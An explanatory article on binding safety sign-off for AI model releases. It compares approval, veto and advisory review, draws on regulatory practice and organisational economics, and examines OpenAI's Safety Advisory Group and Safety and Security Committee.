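# Binding safety sign-off by a body separated from AI development teams

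## What is a binding safety sign-off?

A binding safety sign-off is a rule that forbids a company to take a certain step with a product unless a safety body agrees, or to continue once that body objects, even if the people building the product want to go ahead. Nuclear operators and drug companies have worked under versions of this rule for decades. In artificial intelligence, the product is a model, meaning a trained neural network such as the one behind a chatbot, and the step is usually its public release. The safety body can be a committee, a board, a single officer or an outside organisation. Some AI developers have given such a body the power to approve, delay or stop a model, and many people want stronger versions.

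Placing the body inside or alongside a company is awkward because the body then tends to get its members, its money and most of its information from the developer it has to restrain.

### One model, from training to use

Training a new language model can take months on thousands of chips. A safety body could approve or reject the run before it starts, but with no model to test yet, its members could review only the plans: how large the run will be, how the company will guard the result, and which tests it will carry out and when. The body could decide again during the run, because engineers save snapshots of the partly trained model and can test them. Early review is useful because dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after release, as Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

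After the training run ends, the company starts using the model itself. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems before, or without, any public release. Programmers have the model write code, and researchers let it run experiments, perhaps with access to the company's files and computers. A safety body whose powers cover only public release has no say over any of this, even though, as Schuett notes, thieves might already be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network.

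Public release comes next. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can restrict or withdraw that access later, so a power to stop the model after release is very useful. That power is of little use if the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, because it cannot take them back.

New facts about a model emerge after its release. Users find ways around the safeguards, the developer connects the model to new tools, or somebody discovers an ability that nobody tested for. A safety body whose power continues after release could respond by ordering restrictions or withdrawing its earlier approval. Regulators in other fields have this power. Under the *Licence condition handbook* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the regulator may modify, revise or withdraw a consent it has already given.

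### What happens when evidence is missing

Suppose the developer plans to release the model on a Monday. The safety body has asked for a test of whether the model can break into computer networks, but the test is still unfinished on the Friday before, so nobody knows if the model is dangerous in this way. Whether the release goes ahead depends on the kind of power the body holds.

Positive approval and veto are both forms of binding sign-off. Under positive approval, the developer may not release the model until the safety body says yes, so the release is blocked if the body says nothing or a test result is missing. Under a veto, the developer may release the model unless the body says no. Members can still object because a test is unfinished, but they have to do it before the release date and be willing to stop a launch without having found any danger. Under advisory review, the body makes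 a recommendation and somebody else decides. If the members report that they do not know whether the model is dangerous, the chief executive can still release it. Advisory review is therefore not binding, however seriously the chief executive takes the advice.

British nuclear regulation uses positive approval. When the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) places a hold point on an activity at a licensed site, the operator may not continue until ONR issues a formal consent. ONR's powers to do this are legally binding on every licensee. If an operator submits incomplete paperwork, it gets no consent and the activity remains on hold.

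American drug regulation is a useful comparison because it uses both vetoes and positive approval. Under *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company's application to test a new drug on people takes effect 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives it, unless the FDA orders a hold. This gives the FDA 30 days to veto a trial before it can begin. Marketing a drug ordinarily requires the FDA's prior approval, but the Code's *21 CFR 312* exempts trial drugs from that requirement so that companies can ship them for testing. The more troubling trials, those run under an exception from informed consent, need the FDA's prior written authorisation, according to the Code's *Investigational New Drug Application (IND)*.

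In practice, positive approval and a veto differ mainly in who suffers from delay. Under positive approval, the developer loses days of sales when a test is slow or incomplete, so it has every reason to finish the test. Under a veto, the same delay leaves reviewers less time to decide. The FDA acknowledged this pressure when it defended its rules on holds in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, describing a process that gives reviewers little time to decide whether studies should begin or continue. Careful drafting can reduce the difference, for instance by starting the review period only once the developer has handed over every result. Positive approval can also fail, since a slow safety body can hold up a harmless model for weeks, and one that habitually approves on thin evidence gives no more protection than a body with no power.

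### What separation consists of

The body's power is different from its members' freedom to use it. Separation means that the reviewers do not share the developers' managers, budget, pay incentives or career prospects. It is always partial and can vary in degree on each of these points.

NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses a scheme from the engineering body IEEE to define three kinds of independence for independent verification and validation (IV&V), a check on software by people who did not write it. Technical independence means the reviewers use their own expertise to assess the work. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the review, chooses what to examine and how, and sets its own schedule. Financial independence means the money for the review is held outside the development organisation. NASA adds that projects may also fund the service directly, which makes financial independence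 less clear-cut in practice.

The independence of a safety body at an AI developer depends largely on whom the reviewers report to and whether that person is also responsible for the launch date, who can cut their budget, and who appoints and dismisses them. It also depends on whether they hold company shares that would gain value from a release, whether they may later seek jobs with the teams they review, and whether they run their own tests or read the developers' summaries. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, puts most weight on appointment, dismissal and funding. His model is the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and whom the president can remove only for cause. The Fed funds itself with interest on its own securities instead of an annual grant from Congress.

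Four types of body come up often. The table gives a typical arrangement for each, though a company can change any part of it.

| Body | Answers to | Money and pay | Appointment and removal | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team under the head of research | The person who also runs the training | Research budget; often company shares | Head of research | Plentiful and first-hand |
| Officer reporting to the chief executive | Chief executive | Company budget; chief executive sets pay | Chief executive, unless the board must agree | Good, through the officer's own staff |
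| Committee of the board | The full board | Company pays the members' fees | The board, or whoever elects it | Mostly what executives pass on |
| Outside organisation | Its own governing body or a government | Its own funds, or the developer's fees | Its own governing body, though the developer may be able to end the contract | What the developer or the law lets it see |

Bodies lower in the table are more separate from the development teams, but they mostly get less first-hand information. A safety team under the head of research may hear about a worrying result in conversation, while a board committee may hear about it a month later or never. Schuett describes a common form of this problem, in which non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they think the board wants to hear. Caputo found a more serious form at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.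 In October 2024, its board needed reports from internal groups in order to check the chief executive, who controlled the membership of those groups.

Rule-writers can also move a body along the scale without changing its type, most clearly in the case of the officer. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the chief risk officer of certain large savings and loan holding companies, a type of American banking group, to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer's pay must also be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. That officer is better placed than one who answers to the chief executive alone.

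The type of body doesn't determine what power it has. A company could require its in-house safety team to approve every release, or it could hire a fully separate outside organisation and ask only for advice. The in-house team could block a release, but its boss could punish it for doing so. The outside organisation could speak freely but would have no power to block a release.

### The three lines

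Companies in other industries, especially finance, commonly divide this work into three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, set out the current version in *The Three Lines Model* (2020). The first line is the people who deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it, which at an AI developer would be the research and product teams. The second line is specialists who help manage risk, monitor and challenge the first line, and usually set risk limits. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management, checks whether the other two lines do their risk work properly, and reports to the board. Schuett distinguishes the second and third lines by what the board hears from each: the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of audit reports how far to trust that assessment. In 2024, he saw no sign in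 public information that the leading AI developers had adopted the model.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has turned the idea into fairly exact conditions in its guidelines for large banks (OCC, 2023). It expects the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive. No executive from a revenue-earning unit may oversee the risk managers, who write policies limiting concentrated risks that the revenue-earning units must follow. If the risk managers' assessment differs significantly from the chief executive's, they take the disagreement to the board. The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but the OCC has proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt many banks (OCC, 2025).

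The first line can always stop its own work, but it has the most to lose by doing so. The second line normally has some power to stop work through limits that the first line may not exceed, and a company can also give it a veto over particular decisions. This power is restricted because the second line is part of management, and its disputes with the chief executive end up before the board. Internal audit normally has no power to stop work. It reports problems, and the board or managers may or may not act on the report.

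The Institute of Internal Auditors holds that nobody can be independent of management and also take on management's responsibilities. A chief risk officer who reports directly to the board gains some independence but is still part of management. In the institute's view, people who set limits and policies are doing management's work, so somebody else has to review it.

A safety body with binding sign-off therefore fits the scheme badly. It decides whether a model is released, which is second-line work, but its supporters want it to be about as independent of management as the third line. The combination seems at least partly workable, since the bank guidelines give a second-line officer many of the protections that an auditor has. But as the auditors point out, a body that approves models cannot also assure the board that its approvals are sound, so another unit has to check its work.

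### Getting past the safety body

An override is any way of getting past the safety body's decision. If the body refused to approve the Monday release, the chief executive might overrule it openly, if the rules allow it. The company might replace two members and ask again. It might cut the body's staff so that the members can't run the test that led to the refusal next time, or withhold the results from them. It might also describe the model as an update to an older one, since updates may not need approval.

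Open ways of weakening an independent review at least leave a trace. Quieter ways can look like ordinary management and can happen without any ill will toward the reviewers. Writers on software review have worried about them for years. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that badly adjusted requirements can compromise independent review by reducing its scope. The US National Academies observed that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut independent checks when large, hurried changes call for more of them.

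This is why written authority to block a model is not enough. The body also needs to know which models to block, and its members need enough job security to block another one later. Knowledge tends to come from working closely with developers, while security tends to come from keeping a distance from them, so it is unclear whether a body can have both, along with the authority to stop the organization that hosts it.

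## Why separate those who approve from those who build?

Developers usually know their model better than anyone else, so taking the approval decision away from them requires a good reason. The usual reason is that they bear most of the losses from a delay but only part of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. How much this matters depends on how risky the model is, as a small calculation shows.

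### When is it right to stop a model?

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not estimates. Let p be the chance that a model causes harm H if the company releases it. Let D be the cost of wrongly delaying a safe model, such as lost sales and benefits that users have to wait for. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pH. Stopping it costs D if it was safe, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p)D. Stopping is right when

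pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(D + H).

If the harm would be a hundred times as bad as the delay, H is 100D and the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose the builder suffers all of the loss from delay but only a tenth of the harm, because most of the harm would fall on strangers. The builder then counts the harm as 10D instead of 100D, and stops only when the risk is above 1/11, or about 9%.

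Separation changes the decision only when the risk is between 1% and 9%. Below that range, the builder rightly releases the model, and above it, even a selfish builder stops. At a risk of 5%, for example, releasing the model has an expected harm of 5D and stopping it has an expected loss of 0.95D, so the model should be stopped. But the builder counts only 0.5D of the harm, which is less than the loss from stopping, and so releases the model.

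A reviewer can also be too cautious. One who loses nothing from delay will accept no risk of harm, and so will stop a model that has a one in 10,000 chance of causing it. The loss from the delay is then about a hundred times the expected harm it prevents.

| Who decides | Share of harm borne | Share of delay cost borne | Stops when risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who bears every cost | 100% | 100% | about 1% |
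| Builder | 10% | 100% | about 9% |
| Reviewer with a small stake in delay | 10% | 1% | about 0.1% |
| Reviewer with no stake in delay | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewer with equal stakes | 10% | 10% | about 1% |

The last row is encouraging because it means reviewers can decide well without bearing the full harm of a catastrophe, as long as harm and delay affect them in the right proportion.

Which error is worse depends on the mix of models. Suppose a company has twenty harmless models and one with a 5% risk. A builder who releases all of them causes an avoidable expected loss of about 4D. A reviewer who blocks all of them wastes 20D. If there are only two harmless models for each risky one, the reviewer wastes 2D, which is less than the builder loses. So the case for separation is much stronger for a company's most capable models than for its routine updates.

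The calculation assumes that everybody agrees on p, but much of the argument before a release is likely to be about p itself. It also leaves out the honest mistakes a second check may catch, whatever anyone's incentives are. Nor does it account for competitors. If one is about to release a similar model anyway, stopping this one prevents less harm. If half the harm would happen regardless, the right threshold roughly doubles to 2%.

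Banks have struggled with similar risks. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, describes traders who in effect sold insurance against rare events before the 2008 financial crisis. The premiums looked like profit in normal times. Risk managers were supposed to stop the bank from treating all of that money as income and make sure it set aside enough capital, but they failed. The episode supports the worry about builders, but it also suggests that appointing separate reviewers may achieve little.

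Most of the banking literature nevertheless favours a strong, independent risk function, partly because executives' pay rewards risk-taking, according to *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015). In that literature, a bank's governing bodies choose how much risk to accept and the risk managers measure it. The same division of work might restrain an over-cautious safety body. A board or government could fix the 1% threshold in advance, so the reviewers would only have to estimate p.

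### Bonuses for speed

A developer who cares about strangers may still neglect safety if the company rewards something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why with a model of a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks.

One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is a homeowner who hires a builder to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. They assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work without any bonus. If he is paid a flat fee, he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours he spends on speed earn him extra money, so he puts all his hours into speed. The best contract is therefore a flat fee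 with no bonus.

This result is extreme because of the assumptions. Real engineers have professional pride and reputations to protect, so a bonus for speed would probably erode their care gradually. But the problem fits AI development quite well. Anyone can see whether a model launched on schedule, but it is much harder to see how thoroughly somebody searched for dangerous abilities, because a careful search and a lazy one can both find nothing.

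The company could weaken the rewards for speed, or it could split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then pay strong incentives for the measurable work without drawing attention away from the rest. At an AI developer, engineers could earn bonuses for shipping while reviewers received a flat salary. Their model also implies tighter limits on outside activities for people on flat pay, since they have no commission to keep them focused on the job. For reviewers, those limits might cover consulting work or investments in the industry.

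Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks can't be split into separate jobs. A factory worker, for example, may always be able to work faster by taking less care, however the job is defined. Many safety-related choices in AI are like this. Engineers decide which data to leave out of training and whether to follow up an odd result late in the evening, and a later reviewer can't make those choices for them.

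The company could make the engineers' bonuses depend on the reviewer's approval. This would give them a reason to care about safety, but mainly about the parts that the reviewer tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom recount a similar case, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating. A developer could similarly train a model on the safety body's test questions.

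### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

Even if a company gives separate reviewers binding sign-off, they may not control the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a subordinate studies several possible projects and proposes one. The superior can study them too, though this takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the proposal, because overruling it blindly might leave her with something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. By this reasoning, a safety body that can form its own view of only one model in five leaves the other four decisions to the developers, even if its charter gives it the final decision on all five.

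A superior with too many subordinates learns less about each of them, so they gain more of the real authority. Urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, checking it uses up much of its useful life, so the superior investigates briefly or not at all. This is a concern for AI companies, which replace their models often. Aghion and Tirole also observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners usually have to rubber-stamp a document if they get involved only after receiving it. A safety body that first hears about a model in the week of its launch will likely have to do the same.

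Giving reviewers more power can reduce what they learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may hold information that would help his superior investigate. He gains from her being better informed if their aims are similar, but if their aims differ sharply, he keeps quiet because she might use it to overrule him. An adviser without a veto might therefore hear about a worrying test result that developers would hide from a reviewer who could cancel the launch. This is a theoretical prediction, and they concede that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to gather.

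Advice alone can fail because managers can overrule even a well-informed adviser, as they did in 1986 when engineers objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe how a poorly informed superior can avoid rubber-stamping. Their superior rubber-stamps because she would rather have an imperfect project than none. If one of the projects would lose her money, she can refuse everything until the subordinate supplies evidence that rules that project out. This is effectively positive approval, and it works only with evidence that the reviewers can verify for themselves, such as test results they can reproduce rather than an engineer's assurance that the model seemed fine.

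A body that can only object after release is in a weaker position. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who lets work start without her approval and can stop it later at a high cost. She stops it only if she discovers that letting it continue would cost even more. For an AI company, withdrawing a model that millions of customers already use would be very expensive.

### Why a reviewer might go easy

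The discussion so far has assumed that reviewers are honest. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, asks what happens when they have reasons to side with the people they supervise. His model has three levels: an owner, a worker, and a supervisor who reports on the worker. In one example, the supervisor is a production engineer who samples the parts the worker makes and reports how many are faulty. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

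If the engineer earns the same wage whatever she reports, she has no reason to lie, and the owner gets her information cheaply. But if the worker can secretly offer her something, she can report fewer faults than she found, and the two can share the benefit. In the most extreme version, the owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to employ an engineer. If the true quality of the parts shows up later, the owner can tie the engineer's reward to it and make her stricter. That remedy is weak for AI, where a serious harm might be very rare or appear years after the approval.

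These favours need not involve money. Tirole mentions respect and affection, a peaceful workshop, and jobs that defence contractors gave to civil servants who had dealt with them. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of French state organisations found that foremen sided with their employees most of the time. Tirole calls some of his evidence casual, but the behaviour is easy to imagine at an AI company. A reviewer who has worked beside the same researchers for three years and hopes to join their team might describe an unclear result favourably without being bribed.

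In Tirole's theory, a supervisor can collude by misreporting what she found. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds that she can also agree in advance not to look. In a safety review, this second kind of collusion could be harder to detect, because every statement in the final report might be true.

Tirole's remedies mostly keep supervisors and workers at a distance. Organisations can move supervisors between groups fairly often, ban payments between supervisor and worker, or bring in outside auditors and consultants whose relationships are short. He notes that consultants are expensive and often have limited access to first-hand information. Outside checkers also need somebody to check them, as countries with a special police force to watch the police have found.

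He also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules, which leave supervisors little room to do favours. For a safety body, that could mean a fixed list of tests that every model has to pass. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) concludes instead that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion with their workers, provided that the collusion harms the organisation and the parties have unequal information. A simpler argument for leaving some discretion in the case of AI is that nobody can write a test for an ability that nobody has thought of. Fixed rules seem best suited to dangers the company already knows about.

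### What separation might cost

Reviewers who work separately from developers hear less first-hand, and their technical skills may also fall behind. If Aghion and Tirole are right, such reviewers will end up approving what they don't understand.

Reviewers can work in the same company as developers without reporting to the same managers. Caputo proposed keeping OpenAI's safety teams inside the company but protecting their members from dismissal. The board would ratify appointments, and a fund that does not depend on the company's growth would pay for the work. Reviewers would keep their access to the developers but have less to fear from them.

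Under this arrangement, reviewers can still form the friendships that worried Tirole, and rotating reviewers to prevent this means losing knowledge. Caputo criticised OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in 2024 partly because its membership changed every year, which left little room for institutional memory. Moving reviewers between projects, while keeping them in the job for many years, may be a reasonable compromise. Nobody in this literature offers a well-supported figure for how often they should move.

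Caputo also accepts that independent teams would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise help deliver the benefits of AI. Both effects belong in D and are a reason to limit the strictest review to models where it could plausibly change the decision.

Separation may also lead developers to treat safety as somebody else's job. Economic theory gives this some support. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding out which project is best. A developer who expects the reviewers to redo every judgement might likewise stop investigating problems before the review.

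But Aghion and Tirole point out that the effect reverses, and more checking makes people behave better, when both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion or embezzlement. So the danger depends partly on what the reviewers do. If they check that developers secured the model's weights and ran the agreed tests, developers should take more care over both. But developers may well stop trying if reviewers unpredictably overrule their judgement.

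The company also shouldn't transfer the whole responsibility to the reviewers. A test after training can't replace care during training, so developers and reviewers have different tasks and each group can answer for its own. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is never optimal to make two people jointly responsible for the same small task, but they assume that one person's effort can fully replace the other's, which isn't true here.

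The last objection is that a veto may change who gets the job. A chief executive who has to give somebody the power to cancel a launch may choose a different person, perhaps someone more agreeable or less perceptive. The fair comparison is therefore between a compliant reviewer with a veto and a perceptive adviser without one. Comparing the same reviewer with and without a veto makes the veto look like pure gain because it ignores this effect on who is chosen.

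Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company develops ten dangerous models. The adviser spots eight and persuades the chief executive to stop six. The compliant veto holder spots only four and blocks all four, so the company is safer with the adviser. But persuasion may get harder as more money depends on the launch. If the adviser wins only a quarter of the arguments, the company stops two models, and the veto holder, who still stops four, does better. A veto is therefore most valuable when commercial pressure is high, which is also when a chief executive has the strongest motive to appoint somebody who won't use it.

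The objection is much weaker if the board has to approve the appointment, as in the American bank guidelines and Caputo's plan. But directors would have to do more than approve the chief executive's choice. If they have no candidates of their own and cannot judge technical ability, the chief executive in effect makes the appointment, and the company may get the tame reviewer anyway.

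## Who can stop a release at AI developers today?

At OpenAI, a group that management appoints reviews a model and advises the chief executive, who decides whether to release it. A committee of the board can then stop the release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated that committee's powers in 2025, so the public has an unusually clear view of how the arrangement is supposed to work.

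### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. It covers biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

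At OpenAI, a release decision starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can first ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outsiders. A second report covers the safeguards, including how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

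The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Management can also decide without the group's participation, since the framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". For example, the chief executive could release a model even if the group refused to give an opinion because a hacking test was unfinished.

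The group is not separate from management either. The chief executive or a designee appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and decides how much staff and money go to carrying out the framework. A member who objects too often may not be reappointed.

The group still has some influence. It decides whether the framework covers a borderline model, which makes it harder for a product team to escape review by calling a new model an update. OpenAI also promises to record the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations and the test results, except for some highly sensitive information. A chief executive who ignored the group would therefore risk colleagues finding out, which could be a deterrent but doesn't give the group binding sign-off.

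Once the chief executive has decided, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. The framework does not require the release to wait for either of them. Based on this document alone, the directors can veto a release only if they hear about a problem in time.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The SSC also began by giving advice. It spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and made recommendations to the full board. In September 2024, OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee of the board (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone, and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman.

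Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with their concerns. Members also receive reports on models already in use and meet regularly with the company's safety and security teams. These meetings let the directors get information from people other than the executives whose decisions they are checking.

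In 2024, the SSC belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business. A year later, OpenAI reorganised the business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the SSC and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion at the time.

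State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to be confident they would not oppose the plan. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed in a memorandum not to object, and that document contains most of what the public knows about the committee's current powers.

### The memorandum with California

On safety and security questions, Clause 8 allows the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to everything SSC members do in that role.

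Clause 8 removes lost profits from D, the loss from delay, and leaves the benefits that users have to wait for. If lost profits made up half of D in the earlier example, the risk at which directors should stop a model would fall from about 1% to about 0.5%. But the rule may be easy to get around. A director could argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, so a delay that reduces profits also harms humanity.

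The Foundation also has money at stake. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, warns that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the SSC's decisions. This could matter even if the committee's members gain nothing personally, because their fellow directors at the Foundation have a charity to fund, and a successful launch could make it much richer.

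Clause 9 comes closest to binding sign-off. It requires the Foundation and the company to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the reorganisation, and the public accounts of that practice describe a committee that receives briefings and can delay a release, which is closer to a veto than to the positive approval the term "approval right" suggests.

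The contract might settle the question, but the memorandum only requires OpenAI to give it to the Attorney General, not to publish it. The committee's older powers come from a nonprofit board resolution of 15 September 2024, which was also unpublished when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment. The group considers the approval right the most important improvement on OpenAI's original plan, but complains that the public can't tell how far it reaches. Both judgements seem fair. In the example of the unfinished hacking test, outsiders can't read the wording that determines whether the model is released on Monday.

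Clause 10 protects the chair, who must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the company. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and gets everything the board regularly receives, plus any other safety information it receives. This access is generous, but if executives don't tell the board about a bad test result, the clause doesn't require anyone to tell the chair.

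Under clause 11, the SSC can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. For example, if a model scored below the High threshold in every category but still behaved in a way that worried the committee, the SSC could halt its release without first showing that it failed a test.

The clause refers to halting a *release*. It is less clear whether the SSC could order OpenAI to stop training a model or using it internally. The committee would have a good argument that it could, because Clause 9 covers "model development and deployment" and the committee may require "mitigation measures" of unspecified kinds. But OpenAI could dispute this, so it would be better to have precise wording before a disagreement arises.

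OpenAI must give the Attorney General advance notice before making any material change to the SSC's authority, but it doesn't need the Attorney General's consent. Clause 11 doesn't set a minimum notice period, which is odd because the memorandum requires at least 21 days' written notice of certain other changes, such as moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California. Still, under clause 11 the SSC "has and will continue to have" its power to halt releases, so the Attorney General could probably treat abolishing that power outright as a breach.

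A committee of part-time directors also needs staff. Under clause 13, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, without charge. The Foundation's board decides what it needs if the two disagree. The SSC could presumably use this clause to obtain its own tests of a model, but the clause doesn't mention the SSC or promise it a budget or any full-time staff. Not For Private Gain argues that it is unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees without dedicated staff and outside experts.

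Another weakness is that the SSC's chair lacks the job security of a Federal Reserve governor. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the reorganisation but gives him no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so that board can presumably replace its members.

Delaware's commitments are very similar to California's. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the rule about considering only the mission, the chair's access to information and the power to halt a release even when thresholds permit it. The list omits the contractual approval right, although Not For Private Gain cites both Delaware's full statement and California's memorandum for that right. The two states also describe one commitment differently, which became important when OpenAI had to find another director.

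### A second director outside the company

When OpenAI reorganised, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. That included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the three people OpenAI had named to the SSC alongside Kolter in September 2024. These directors owe duties to both organisations. The Foundation is supposed to restrain the company, but its directors, even if they are conscientious, would mostly be overseeing a board on which they also sit.

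Clause 14 addresses this in a small way. Within a year of the reorganisation, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", in addition to the SSC's chair, has to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI described this as a plan for an existing director to leave the company's board. Delaware's version calls only for at least two directors, including the chair, who don't serve on the company's board.

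The overlap between the two boards grew after July 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, would join both. It shrank in September, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board only as a nonvoting observer. If nobody else has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

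Christiano plainly satisfies Delaware's version. He satisfies California's if "current" means serving when the year runs out, but not if it means serving when the memorandum was signed in October 2025, because he joined 11 months later. The Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the two states in general terms but did not claim that he fulfils this particular commitment.

The committee is better under the looser reading, because moving a director from two boards to one would have met the strict wording without adding new knowledge. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new, independent director with relevant expertise. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. But he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he isn't a complete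 outsider.

Shareholders also have less power over directors who serve only on the Foundation's board, such as Kolter and Christiano. Not For Private Gain points out that shareholders can dismiss members of the company's board with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve on both the SSC and the company's board, shareholders could dismiss them for halting a profitable model.

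### Who can enforce the agreement

The memorandum is a contract with a state, which makes it stronger than a company policy. OpenAI can't end it without the Attorney General's consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to the Attorney General twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter.

According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general could also use their general power over charities. If the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, they could act against its members for breaching their duty to the mission. This would let a state enforce the SSC's duty to block a dangerous release, as well as its right to do so.

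It would also be hard to use. An attorney general would have to learn about the decision, probably after the release, and then show that the directors had the wrong motives. The state can charge OpenAI for outside experts only when they review the changes that require 21 days' notice, which don't include reviews of individual models. Not For Private Gain calls for the states to require that the SSC's important decisions be recorded in writing at the time, because a court would otherwise have little to examine except the directors' recollections.

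The state can also sue without relying on the memorandum. In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued the Foundation and the company under unfair competition and public nuisance laws (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

The *Preparedness Framework* is older than the reorganisation and still refers to a single OpenAI board. In it, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version, so it appears to have made its first Critical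 designation under the old rules.

The gap matters because the old framework gives little guidance on Critical models. It requires safeguards while OpenAI is developing such a model, even if the company never plans to release it. But the decision-making appendix deals mostly with deployments and does not name anyone who must agree before training continues.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This looks like positive approval, and it applies earlier than public release. However, the document may not require reviewers from outside the development team. It says that OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, and a review by the team's own managers might satisfy that wording.

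OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to comply with Californian and European law. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. On who decides, the framework refers readers back to the appendix that gives the chief executive the final decision. It also has the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for the purposes of EU law, but does not expressly give them the power to stop a release.

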